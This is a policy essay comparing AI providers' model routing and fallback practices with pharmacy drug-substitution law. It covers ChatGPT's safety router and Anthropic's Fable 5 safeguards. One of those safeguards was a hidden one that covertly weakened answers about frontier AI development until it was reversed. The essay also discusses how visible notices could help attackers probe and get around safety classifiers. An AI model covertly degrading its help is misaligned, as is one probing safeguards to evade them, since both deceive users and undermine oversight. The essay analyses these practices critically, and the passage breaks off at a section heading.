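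Anthropic says it charges for these blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it picked categories where it measures few false positives. A low false-positive rate may protect honest customers less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the biology check is meant to catch a large share of questions with both harmless and harmful uses, including ones about toxicology and drug design. A drug researcher's legitimate question can therefore cost extra without counting as a false positive.

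Anthropic makes the charge easy to see. Its apps show when a switch happens and label the answer with the model that produced it, and developers get a record of the tokens used in each attempt. Developers have to turn fallback on. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic sends later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so the customer doesn't pay for the same refusal at every turn.

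### When the seller gains and the buyer cannot see it

A router repeatedly judges whether a cheaper model will be good enough. Most of these judgments are easy, but when one is close, a provider that profits from the cheaper model has a reason to choose it. The provider can do this without being dishonest, by setting the router's threshold for using the expensive model a little higher than its customers would. Customers can complain, choose another model or cancel if they can see which model answered, but otherwise they have little chance to push back. Providers should therefore disclose cost routing whenever they gain from it and the customer cannot see it.

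Both conditions matter. A developer whose bill lists Sonnet at Sonnet's rate knows which model was used and has already received the saving. A free user whose question went to a reasoning model in 2025 might have minded the wait, but OpenAI was spending money on that user, not saving it. A subscriber who picks a large model from a menu and silently gets a small one meets both conditions. Some subscribers have sued over whether their plans delivered what they paid for.

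This rule is weak because only the provider knows when it gains. A provider that serves a model with a lower list price and charges the customer the same has probably saved money, but list prices don't settle every case. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* said that some subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort where a preset had offered GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Running a different model with more reasoning could cost OpenAI more or less than before. A simpler rule would presume a gain whenever the customer's price does not fall, and let the provider show otherwise.

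Providers can reasonably reply that the savings pay for free access and higher limits. Free users pay nothing, so there is no price to reduce, and a free service may be possible only with a cheap model. Subscriptions also pool light and heavy users, and some heavy users may cost more to serve than they pay. Using a smaller model for their easy questions could let everyone ask more.

Savings from routing are not set aside for users. OpenAI raised its limits after a public backlash, and four months later it withdrew automatic reasoning from free users. Subscribers can't check whether the savings from their requests went to higher limits, other people's free accounts or the company's losses. A provider that wants to argue that users benefit from the savings could return them visibly by counting a request answered by a smaller model as less than a full request against the monthly limit. GitHub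 does something similar on its older annual plans, where a request that would normally count as 1 counts as 0.9 when the router chooses the model.

The reply is also a stronger argument for routing than for not telling users about it. Pharmacists in California can keep part of what a generic saves, but they still have to tell the patient about the substitution. Some sellers of routing software already disclose more than that. Lo's *AutoRouter* describes a page where customers of the software company LiteLLM can see their estimated savings against a comparison model, much as Florida pharmacists have to state the price difference.

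Cursor's reason for hiding model names suggests a better argument against disclosure. People who see a small model's name probably sometimes distrust a good answer and run the request again on a large model, which wastes the savings for everyone. Patients and doctors also distrusted generic drugs, including many that were as good as the brand. But California and Florida require pharmacists to tell patients when they substitute a generic, and generics still came to dominate American prescriptions.

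## Routing for safety and the case for silence

Providers have better reasons to stay silent about switching models when they do it for safety than when they do it to save money. A safety switch may earn them nothing, and a notice could upset a person in crisis or help someone misuse a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed answers for safety reasons without telling the user at the time, and both disclosed more after users objected.

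### ChatGPT's safety router

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said it was doing this because its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate. According to heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, the company was facing lawsuits in the United States over claims that ChatGPT had helped a teenager commit suicide.

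Later that month, subscribers who had selected GPT-4o complained that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI had begun testing a router that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the switch applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

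Users who had picked GPT-4o from the menu got a different model each time the router switched them. The trigger also seemed to have widened since the announcement. The Decoder pointed out that it had gone from "acute distress" to any sensitive or emotional subject, and cited one user's technical review, which found that even harmless personal messages often went to a stricter model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a subscriber who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and called the model menu "basically UI theater".

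Naming the model only on request was weak disclosure, because a user had to suspect a switch before asking, and the answer could be wrong. OpenAI warns in its help text that a reply's description of its model is generated text and "can be mistaken or generic". A participant quotes this warning in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a forum thread started by Diana (2025).

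On October 3 OpenAI began routing the messages to GPT-5 Instant when users had sent them to a non-reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update had made Instant as good as GPT-5 Thinking at handling distress, and Instant answers faster. OpenAI kept its policy of naming the model when asked. It later added a label, "Used GPT-5", under replies to the rerouted messages, with a short explanation that some sensitive conversations go to models that handle them with extra care.

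Some users were dissatisfied with the label. A participant in Diana's thread said it was invisible in the mobile app and appeared on desktop only when the user hovered over a tiny icon. In another forum post, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complained that the menu still showed GPT-4o after GPT-5 had answered, and asked OpenAI to explain what triggered the switch. GPT-4o has been unavailable in ChatGPT since February 2026, so users can no longer select it there and be switched to another model.

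*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, gives OpenAI's evidence that the switch helped people. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from serious mental health conversations. The October version of GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in conversations about problems such as psychosis, and 52 percent fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. These differences are large, although OpenAI organized the comparison itself and the experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The comparison does not show how well the models that took over in September performed. On an automated test of mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the October version.

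Some users thought that safety was an excuse for saving money, since GPT-5 was cheaper than GPT-4o. That does not fit the original design well, because reasoning models usually cost more per answer than chat models. OpenAI also estimates that only about 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so it would be hard to save much by rerouting those. The saving could be larger if the router caught far more messages, as users alleged, but they had no good way to check whether it did.

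### Claude Fable 5's open and hidden safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new classifiers, separate AI systems that screened each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (here meaning the use of Claude's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". It admitted that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would flag some harmless requests, but expected them to act in less than 5 percent of sessions.

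Anthropic left a fourth safeguard out of the launch announcement and described it only in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. It covered the development of frontier (the most advanced) language models, including work such as building training systems or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, under which this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its help less effective, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model internally. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

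The hidden safeguard weakened Fable 5 without replacing it with another model, so a customer who requested Fable 5 still got an answer from it. A record of model names would have shown nothing unusual, and the customer would presumably have paid the full price.

Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards. It also wanted to hold back people willing to break its terms of service, which already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models.

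Anthropic later explained why it had hidden the restriction, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one, it said, could be narrower, so the company could release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

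AI researchers reacted angrily within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while holding back everyone else.

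Some critics objected mainly to the silence. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its rights to use the visible fallbacks, though they were frustrating. He asked why it had not simply used a classifier for AI research too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but made "a serious mistake" in how it applied it. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

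Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology. It revised its *System Card* (2026) on June 11 and listed the change among the corrections at the front. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

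The visible approach has since become Anthropic's standard one. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the subjects that trigger a switch on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The apps announce each switch, label the answer, and set the model menu to the fallback model for the rest of the conversation. Users can turn automatic switching off. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of sending them to a fallback model. It describes similar rules for its next tier of models in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, where it promises that "all fallbacks are transparent".

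### Policy, topics and messages

A provider can disclose that it has a policy of changing some answers for safety, which topics trigger the policy, and whether the policy affected a particular message. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed different parts of this information.

| Case | Did users learn that the policy existed? | Did they learn the topics? | Did they learn that it had acted on their message? |
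|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Yes, in a blog post | Only vaguely | Only if they asked |
| ChatGPT, after the label | Yes | Only vaguely | Yes, if they found the label |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity and biology | Yes, at launch | Yes | Yes, by a notice |
| Fable 5, frontier development, at launch | Yes, but only in the system card | Yes, with examples | No |
| Fable 5, frontier development, after the reversal | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a notice |

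Publishing the policy lets outsiders argue about it. Critics were able to force Anthropic to change course only because its system card described the hidden safeguard. Because the criticism fell on a company that had disclosed its safeguard, a less scrupulous competitor might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. That is a good reason to require every provider to disclose such policies. Disclosure gives little away, since anyone trying to misuse a model already expects safeguards.

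A list of the topics that trigger routing helps people plan. Anthropic now tells professional biologists that it does not recommend Fable for their research, so they can choose another model before they start. A category like "sensitive and emotional topics" is much less useful to a novelist, who can hardly avoid them. The list can still be fairly general, because a biologist needs to know that it includes drug design but doesn't need to know the exact wording that sets off the classifier.

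People need disclosure about the particular message to know how to read its answer. If a company discloses only the policy and the topics it covers, people may doubt answers that the policy didn't affect. By Anthropic's estimates, the safeguard affected 0.03 percent of traffic, all from 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30 percent of their requests would have been affected. If they sent 1 percent of all traffic, the share would have been 3 percent. Either share is high enough to make a researcher in one of those organizations wonder whether the safeguard was behind every disappointing answer. Lambert concluded that he could not trust the best available model in his own field.

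Anthropic's system card describes a similar problem with a different practice. Businesses may give Claude another name and personality, and Anthropic argues in its guidelines that this is not deceptive because the rules for it are public. Anthropic asked Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, to comment on those guidelines. Its response included the objection that most people using such a product would never have seen the rules, and that "honesty-to-the-system is not honesty-to-the-person". A model's comments carry no special authority, but the objection applies equally to a safeguard described deep in a technical document.

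### Do notices help people get around safeguards?

Anthropic's argument for silence starts with people who deliberately test a safeguard. If a notice appears whenever the safeguard acts, they learn at once that an attempt has failed and can keep revising their attempts until one works. Silence removes that signal. This is the strongest argument for silence, and its claim about notices is plainly true.

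It is less clear how much silence conceals. Someone who asks for help with training software can run the code to see how well it performs. A rich competitor can also compare the answers with those of other models or have its own engineers review them. These checks are slower than reading a notice, and a person who has never seen Fable's best work on a subject might not recognize a weakened version. But independent researchers and students have the fewest means of finding out, and Anthropic had less reason to worry about them.

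Anthropic's choices also count against the argument. It gave notices for cybersecurity and biology, where it feared catastrophic misuse, and stayed silent only about AI development, where it said it was unsure how severe the risks were. If notices made safeguards unworkable, Anthropic should have withheld them for biology first. The visible safeguards seem to have held up fairly well before launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a general way around them, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test.

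Silence mainly gave Anthropic speed and precision. The company could release a narrow safeguard quickly because a hidden safeguard did not have to withstand as much probing. A broader, visible one catches more innocent requests, so some researchers who would have received Fable's full help under the hidden policy now get an Opus answer. Openness therefore leaves some honest users worse off, but they can see what happened and can rephrase the request, go to another company or complain. Anthropic could also have avoided choosing between the two by releasing Fable later or without this restriction.

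A provider can also announce a switch without explaining exactly what caused it. When Anthropic blocks a developer's request, the response gives a broad category, such as cybersecurity. This tells an attacker that the attempt failed, but not which part of the request to change. The risk that attackers will probe a safeguard is therefore a good reason to keep its details secret, but a much weaker reason to hide that it was triggered.

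### Could a notice hurt someone in distress?

The best case for silence about ChatGPT's router is probably that disclosure could make a person in distress stop talking. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they can't go on, and then reads under the reply that a different model has taken over because the conversation is sensitive, might feel judged or passed along. OpenAI did not give this reason in the September announcement or in Turley's statement.

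For the argument to justify silence in general, most of the people who would see the notice would have to be in distress. That is unlikely, because such messages are so rare. OpenAI acknowledges that a system has to tolerate some false positives if it is to catch a useful share of the real cases. Its figure of 0.05 percent for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts means 500 in every million. Imagine a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of all other messages:

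1. It correctly flags 450 messages.
2. It wrongly flags about 10,000 of the remaining 999,500.
3. Only about 4 percent of the flagged messages are real cases.

If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of other messages, about two thirds of its alarms would be false. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's router may do better, especially since it also looks for other kinds of distress. But unless its false alarms are extremely rare, many of the people it switches to another model will be writing a story, asking on a friend's behalf or having an ordinary bad day.

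Silence also does not hide the switch from a person who really is in distress. Users who were attached to GPT-4o noticed when its replies became more guarded. Diana, who used it for fiction, scored its replies to a prompt about guilt at 14 out of 14 before the change and 4 out of 14 afterwards. Her own scores are weak evidence about what caused the change, but they show that she felt a sharp difference. Someone who relied on GPT-4o for comfort might find an unexplained change of tone during a painful conversation more upsetting than a discreet label.

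OpenAI's conduct suggests that it did not consider the information dangerous. ChatGPT would name the model to anyone who asked, including a person in crisis, and OpenAI later labeled the replies for everyone. Providers should take the risk to vulnerable people seriously when deciding how to word a notice and when to show it. In an emergency, details about models should not distract from a crisis line's number. A provider can address that concern with a neutral label or a later notice, without keeping the switch secret permanently.

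### Will people just ignore the notices?

People who see the same warning all day tend to stop reading it. If notices about routing became as common as requests to accept cookies, users might click past the few that mattered, and the provider would have cluttered its product without informing them.

Safety switches do not seem very common. According to Anthropic, more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions at launch involved no fallback. The original restriction on AI development would have affected about 3 requests in 10,000. Too many notices are a more serious concern with routing that saves money, since such a router may choose a model for every message.

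Some people would still see notices constantly. Anthropic tells users who do cybersecurity work to expect frequent fallbacks, even though Fable can help with routine tasks. These users also most need to know which model they are using. After a switch, Anthropic leaves the menu on the Opus model, so a long conversation does not need a new notice for every reply. ChatGPT switched back after each message, which preserved the user's choice but meant that every switched reply needed its own label.

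A label can also be useful when most people ignore it. Few patients read the manufacturer's name on a pill bottle, but someone who develops a rash after a refill may be glad it is there. Similarly, a user may ignore a model's name until an answer seems strangely poor. The ChatGPT users who complained about the label wanted it to be easier to find.

### False alarms nobody can see

Users cannot report a mistake they do not know about. Anthropic asks people to report requests that its classifiers have wrongly flagged, and says that the reports help it narrow the safeguards. Nobody could have sent such a report about the hidden safeguard on Fable 5, because a wrongly flagged user would have seen only a mediocre answer. Anthropic could still have reviewed samples of flagged requests, but without hearing from the users, who could best explain what they were trying to do. Outsiders would also have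 had little way to test its claim that false positives were rare.

Users would find the cause of some false alarms almost impossible to guess. Anthropic's current checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and notes saved from earlier conversations, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. For an essay on the history of computing, a student might upload a folder of papers that includes one on how to build a training system. If that paper caused a switch, a notice would let the student remove it and try again. Without a notice, the student may never connect the paper with the weak essay plan that comes back.

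A mistaken alarm could also affect conversations after the one that caused it. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation if a serious concern arises. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only in rare cases. They may well help the model recognize a threat that builds across several conversations. But if a note came from a misreading of a user's short story, the user would have little chance of correcting the mistake without knowing that the note existed.

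Deliberately weakened answers carry a further danger, because the user may treat a poor result as evidence about the problem itself. An AI researcher might try an idea, see it fail because Fable wrote poor code, and abandon it without learning that the code was at fault. If Opus had openly replaced Fable, the researcher could have allowed for the less capable model. A hidden reduction in quality therefore needs a stronger justification than a hidden switch between two models that both answer as well as they can.

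### When California permits a false label

Pharmacy law addresses a more extreme form of the same question, since it has to cover false labels as well as silence. California's *Business and Professions Code section 4078* bars anyone from putting a false or misleading label on a prescription, and bars prescribers from ordering one, with two exceptions.

One exception, for research, allows a false label if it is a necessary part of a drug study approved by the FDA, or of a legitimate research project on a drug that the FDA has already approved. The other, for treatment, allows a label to contain false information about the drug if, "in the medical judgment of the prescriber", this is appropriate for treating the patient properly. This seems to cover a doctor who wants a patient to take a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, without knowing it.

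Under both exceptions, whoever supplies the drug, normally the pharmacy, must record how the label differs from the container's contents and document the prescriber's order. The prescriber must keep a separate record of that order. Both records must be kept for at least three years. The section does not require anyone to tell the patient afterwards, so Californian law accepts that a patient may sometimes be better off not knowing.

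ChatGPT's router comes closer to the treatment exception than Fable's hidden safeguard does. OpenAI said it switched models to give the user a more helpful answer, and its October figures support that aim. A menu that shows GPT-4o while GPT-5 answers is also fairly close to a false label. But California relies on a prescriber's judgment about one patient. ChatGPT's router applied a general rule to millions of users, and nobody with medical training judged from the novelist's message that she would do better without GPT-4o.

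The hidden safeguard on Fable 5 fails a more basic condition, that it be for the good of the person asking. Anthropic weakened the answers to protect the public from faster AI development, and perhaps also its own position. If a Californian doctor gave a patient a weaker drug because the patient worked for a rival clinic, the treatment exception would not apply. It would not apply if the doctor did so for the public good either, since it covers only the patient's treatment.

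A provider might instead invoke the research exception, since OpenAI described its router as a test. Companies constantly compare versions of their products on users who don't know which version they have. But people in a blinded drug trial normally agree beforehand that they won't know which treatment they are getting, and a ChatGPT subscriber who chose GPT-4o hadn't agreed to anything that specific. When knowing the model's name would spoil a test's results, providers could recruit volunteers and tell them afterwards which model they had used.

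### Who could hold this power over AI users?

The provider is a poor candidate, though an obvious one because it runs the router and can see the conversation. It sells the product, may save money or hold back a competitor by changing an answer, and has no professional relationship with the user. More than 170 clinicians supported OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, some by writing ideal answers or rating replies. But they advised OpenAI on how its models should behave in general, and did not examine the individual users whose messages the router sent to another model.

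A therapist who gives a patient an AI tool to use between sessions would fit California's conditions much better. The therapist knows the patient, answers to a licensing board and could decide that notices about models would feed that patient's delusions about being watched. The company that runs the tool could withhold the notices on the therapist's instruction, and both could keep a record of it. But few people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles have a therapist involved, so this would justify silence in only a few cases.

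When a provider switches a teenager's chat to a different model for safety, it could notify a parent and leave the notice out of the chat. When OpenAI announced its router, it also promised that parents who linked their account to a teenager's could receive an alert if ChatGPT detected acute distress. False alarms would still be possible, but at least one person outside the company could question the switch.

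None of these people could authorize a hidden safeguard that exists to protect the public. A safety regulator might, if a provider could show that notices would defeat a safeguard against a serious danger and that no visible alternative would work. The regulator could limit its permission to one subject and a fixed period, and check samples for false alarms, since users could not report them. It would need to be independent of both the provider and its competitors. This would be a much larger power than section 4078 gives a doctor, because it would allow a company to mislead customers for the benefit of other people.

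Record-keeping would be one of the easier conditions to copy from California. Anthropic requires all traffic on models as capable as Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days, and says it deletes the data after that in almost all cases. A three-year record could leave out the conversations and state what the safeguard did to each answer, when, and who had approved it.

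## Who may refuse a substitution

A doctor can stop a pharmacist from substituting a generic, and in most states the patient can too. If either refuses, the original order stands, and the patient gets the brand if the pharmacy has it. AI services offer some comparable controls, but these differ in who can use them and what the customer gets after refusing.

### The prescriber's override

To refuse a substitution in California, the prescriber must say or handwrite "Do not substitute", or words of similar meaning. A paper form may have a box with those words next to it, but a checkmark counts only if the prescriber personally initials it. Electronic prescriptions need no initials, so the prescriber can type the words or check the box.

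Under Florida Statutes, a prescriber who refuses a substitution must indicate that the prescribed drug is medically necessary. The prescriber must write "MEDICALLY NECESSARY" by hand on a paper prescription, or expressly tell the pharmacist so for an oral one. For an electronic prescription, the prescriber must make "an overt act" to indicate this when sending it.

Neither state accepts a paper form with a preprinted refusal, probably because doctors often write brand names out of habit, as Masson and Steiner suspected. With a preprinted refusal, that habit would block generics for every patient, whereas a handwritten one suggests that the doctor considered the individual prescription. Software could recreate the problem by checking the refusal box automatically. Florida's "overt act" requirement seems to rule that out, but California's wording is less clear.

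In Florida, a prescriber who does nothing allows the pharmacist to substitute a generic, but not a different drug. A nursing home's pharmacist may switch a patient to a different drug on the home's approved list, called a therapeutic interchange, only if the prescriber has agreed to use that list for the patient. Even then, the prescriber can block a particular switch by writing "NO THERAPEUTIC SUBSTITUTION".

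### The patient's refusal

In Florida the purchaser can refuse a generic by asking for the brand, without giving a reason. The purchaser is whoever presents the prescription, so a relative collecting the medicine can refuse on the patient's behalf. California's section 4073 doesn't mention refusal by the patient, but it leaves substitution to the pharmacist's discretion, so a patient can ask for the brand and the pharmacist is free to agree.

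### How often people insist on the brand

Shrank, Liberman and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Requesting “Dispense as Written”*, examined 5.6 million prescriptions from January 2009. Doctors had insisted on the named product in 2.7 percent of them and patients in 2.0 percent. People starting a long-term treatment were less likely to collect their medicine if they or their doctor had insisted. Price may be the reason, since patients paid $44.50 on average for a brand with a generic alternative, compared with about $18 for a generic, according to PharmaTimes' *Curbs on generic dispensing “cost US $7.7 billion a year”*. But the study shows only an association. CVS Caremark, whose profits depend partly on which drugs people take, funded it and employed three of the researchers.

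Overrides look rarer in Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older Americans. *Factors Associated With Prescriptions for Branded Medications* (Socal, Bai and Anderson, 2021) covers 169 million claims from 2017 for drugs available in both brand-name and generic forms. Pharmacies dispensed the brand in 4.9 percent of cases. The prescriber had asked for it in 16.9 percent of those cases and the patient in 13.5 percent, or about 0.8 and 0.7 percent of all the claims. The two studies counted different things, so they don't show that overrides became less common.

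Even rare overrides are expensive. Socal and colleagues estimate that generics would have saved Medicare $1.67 billion that year and patients $270 million. Medicare would probably have saved less than that, because the estimate leaves out manufacturers' rebates. Patients bore about 14 percent of the extra cost, and the 2009 figures give almost the same share. For the epilepsy drug Lamictal, the brand cost patients about $24 more per claim than the generic and Medicare about $1,043 more.

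Doctors seem to use the override mostly where a switch could be dangerous. Eight of the ten drugs with the highest share of prescriber requests treat epilepsy, and a small change in how much of the drug the body absorbs can bring seizures back. Half of the ten drugs that patients most often insisted on treat high blood pressure, where the medical case for a brand is less clear.

Insurers pay most of the bill for prescription drugs, so it makes sense to ask doctors to take a deliberate step each time they refuse a substitute. But a developer pays the full price of the model it names, so one setting should be enough to refuse substitutes for every request. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee is more like an insured patient, because the provider pays the extra cost when the subscriber insists on a large model. The provider can control that cost by limiting how often subscribers use the model,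 while still respecting their choice.

### Who takes the prescriber's place?

A user who picks a model from a menu both makes the choice and is affected by any substitution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept it when GPT-6 arrived, while those who had chosen "Latest" moved to GPT-6. That seems fair, since choosing a particular model is more deliberate than choosing an alias.

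Developers who pin a model version are most like the doctor who can refuse a substitution, but developers can also give up that power in advance by building on an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes "chat-latest", a regularly updated alias for the newest model in ChatGPT, and recommends the GPT-6.2 models for production use instead. Anyone who builds on "chat-latest" has little ground to object when OpenAI changes the model behind it.

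An employer's administrator is more like a hospital committee that decides which drugs the pharmacy will stock. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says that administrators control which models members can use and can vary this by role. The employer also pays, so it has a reason to prefer cheaper models. For a time in 2026, OpenAI let administrators redirect reasoning requests from the "Auto" setting to a smaller model, Thinking mini, which used no credits. Members could still select the full Thinking model by name if their employer allowed it.

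It was sensible to let the administrator decide which models were on the menu and what "Auto" meant, while still honoring a member's explicit choice. An employer that can't afford a model should remove it from the menu, so that members can see it's unavailable, rather than keep it listed and send their requests to another model.

### When users never see the choice

Suppose a company sells clinics a tool that summarizes medical records. Its developers tested several models and pinned one, but the clinics' staff see only the tool's name. If the pinned model blocks a request, someone has to decide whether another model may write the summary.

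The developer has the best claim to decide. It knows which models passed its tests, and the clinics will blame it for bad summaries. A nurse would have no basis for choosing between two unfamiliar models. The AI provider usually couldn't ask the nurse, because its response goes to the developer's software.

But a developer is less independent than a doctor, who normally earns nothing from the pharmacist's choice of product. The developer pays for every token and may keep the savings from a cheaper fallback. The clinic therefore needs its own protection, and could require in its purchase contract that the tool stop if only an untested model is available. The nurse wouldn't have to judge models, but would need a way to work without the summary, such as reading the record directly.

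Letting users refuse a substitution matters less in a recipe app, where few would do so and little depends on the answer. The developer should still decide in advance which models may be used as substitutes, since users can't protect themselves from a substitution they don't know about.

### The controls on offer

The main controls in late 2026 differ both in what happens automatically and in what a refusal brings:

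| Event | What the service does | How to refuse | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app blocks a request | Usually switches to a less capable model | Turn off automatic switching | Conversation pauses |
| Claude blocks a developer's request | Returns a refusal unless the developer has set up fallback | Leave fallback off | No answer |
| Microsoft Foundry retires a model version | Upgrades the deployment if the developer chose an upgrade option | Choose "NoAutoUpgrade" | Deployment stops working |
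| ChatGPT user reaches a limit on reasoning | May continue with another model | No setting described | User can wait for the reset |
| ChatGPT retires a model | Continues old chats on a newer model | No setting described | User can stop using the chat |

Claude's apps have a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", which is on by default. According to Anthropic, a user who turns it off can edit a blocked message and try again, or send it to a less capable model themselves. The setting applies to every conversation, but a user who has turned it off still decides what to do each time a message is blocked.

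For developers, unlike app users, substitution is off by default. Developers who turn it on can let Anthropic choose the fallback model, or they can name up to three from a permitted list so that only models they have tested are used. This resembles Florida's rule for nursing homes, where a different drug needs agreement in advance. Substituting by default is easier to defend in the apps than it would be for developers, because app users see a notice and most people probably prefer some answer to none.

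Testers are an exception, because a substitute's answer can spoil their results. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that one testing company, Artificial Analysis, counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers in Fable's scores. Another, Vals AI, published one set of scores with the fallback answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. On a test of long tasks, evaluators found that Fable refused about 35 percent of the tasks and that some switches to Opus came partway through, so they also compared models on the tasks Fable had completed alone.

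ChatGPT offers fewer ways to refuse a weaker model. On the $200 Pro plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro automatically moves to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. In March 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini as a fallback that paying users could receive after reaching a limit but couldn't select from the menu.

Users can refuse extra reasoning more easily. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a "Higher intelligence" setting that controls whether ChatGPT adds reasoning while a user has Instant selected. The extra reasoning can use up the user's allowance. On Plus and Pro, Instant no longer moves to a higher level by itself, even if the user types "think harder".

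These choices don't seem to block safety switches. In October 2026, OpenAI's help text told users that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety", and in November OpenAI was still warning Enterprise customers that older models might route requests for safety. The December version of the help text no longer included the October sentence.

### Refusing the substitute without getting the original

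A right to refuse a substitute does not include a right to the original, because requiring a provider to supply something needs a separate justification. The drug substitution sections of California and Florida law let a prescriber rule out a generic, but neither requires the pharmacy to stock the brand. An AI provider could likewise respect every refusal of a substitute model and still decline to answer.

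Suppose a biologist has turned off automatic switching and asks Fable about a toxin. If the safety check blocks the question, the biologist can refuse an answer from Opus but can't require Fable to answer. Otherwise anyone could get around the safeguard by turning down the fallback. A user who wants the original model needs a reason, much as a doctor in Florida has to certify medical necessity to prevent a generic drug substitution. Anthropic has programs for such users that give verified life sciences organizations access to its most capable models for internal research and loosen some cybersecurity restrictions for approved users.

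ChatGPT's safety router is a harder case. In a forum thread, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying user complained of being unable to lock a chat to GPT-4o and asked whether OpenAI planned an opt-out. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to guarantee answers from GPT-4o, because it handled serious distress worse than later models in OpenAI's tests. But OpenAI could still have let users pause the chat instead of switching models. A novelist whose scene triggered the router would lose little by waiting or rewording it. A person in crisis should never be left with only an error message, so details of a crisis line should appear whatever the user has chosen.

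During an outage, the customer has to wait or accept another model, unless another host is running the same model in the same way. Anthropic's fallback for developers doesn't start when a model is overloaded or fails, so the developer gets the error and decides what to do. OpenRouter, by contrast, can switch models after an outage. Switching suits a shop's chatbot, but it may be better to stop a long coding job, because tests by Ganz and colleagues suggest that returning to the stronger model later may not restore the lost quality.

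Microsoft says that a developer who chooses "NoAutoUpgrade" on Foundry gets errors once the model is retired. Under the other two options, Microsoft switches the developer to a successor, either at retirement or, according to the company, within two weeks of a new version becoming the default. OpenAI also stops accepting developers' requests for a model after the model's shutdown date. But when it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, it continued users' existing conversations on newer models.

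The case for a right to keep the original model is strongest when the provider still runs it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT but remain available to developers, so subscribers lost a model that OpenAI was still selling to other customers. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that losing a familiar model can be disappointing and offers users ways to adjust the new one's personality. Adjusting the personality doesn't help someone who wanted the old model's judgment or had tested its answers.

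A permanent right to refuse a substitution would go too far. Providers would have to reserve computers for every old model as its users dwindled, and keep offering models they now consider less safe. A promise with an end date is more practical. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives June 9, 2027, a year after the model's release, as the earliest retirement date, so developers know the minimum time they have to test a replacement.

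Refusing a substitute is useful to a tester or a clinic that would rather have no answer than one from the wrong model, even without a right to the original. But an AI customer who refuses may find that nobody else offers the requested model, whereas a patient who turns down a generic can take the prescription and the money to another pharmacy. Refusing can also cost money, since Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even if the developer has left fallback off. To make refusal a fair choice, a provider should normally charge nothing for a request it declines to answer. If a model sold as part of a subscription stays unavailable for long, the provider should let the subscriber leave with a refund for the unused time.

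## What notice should say, when and to whom

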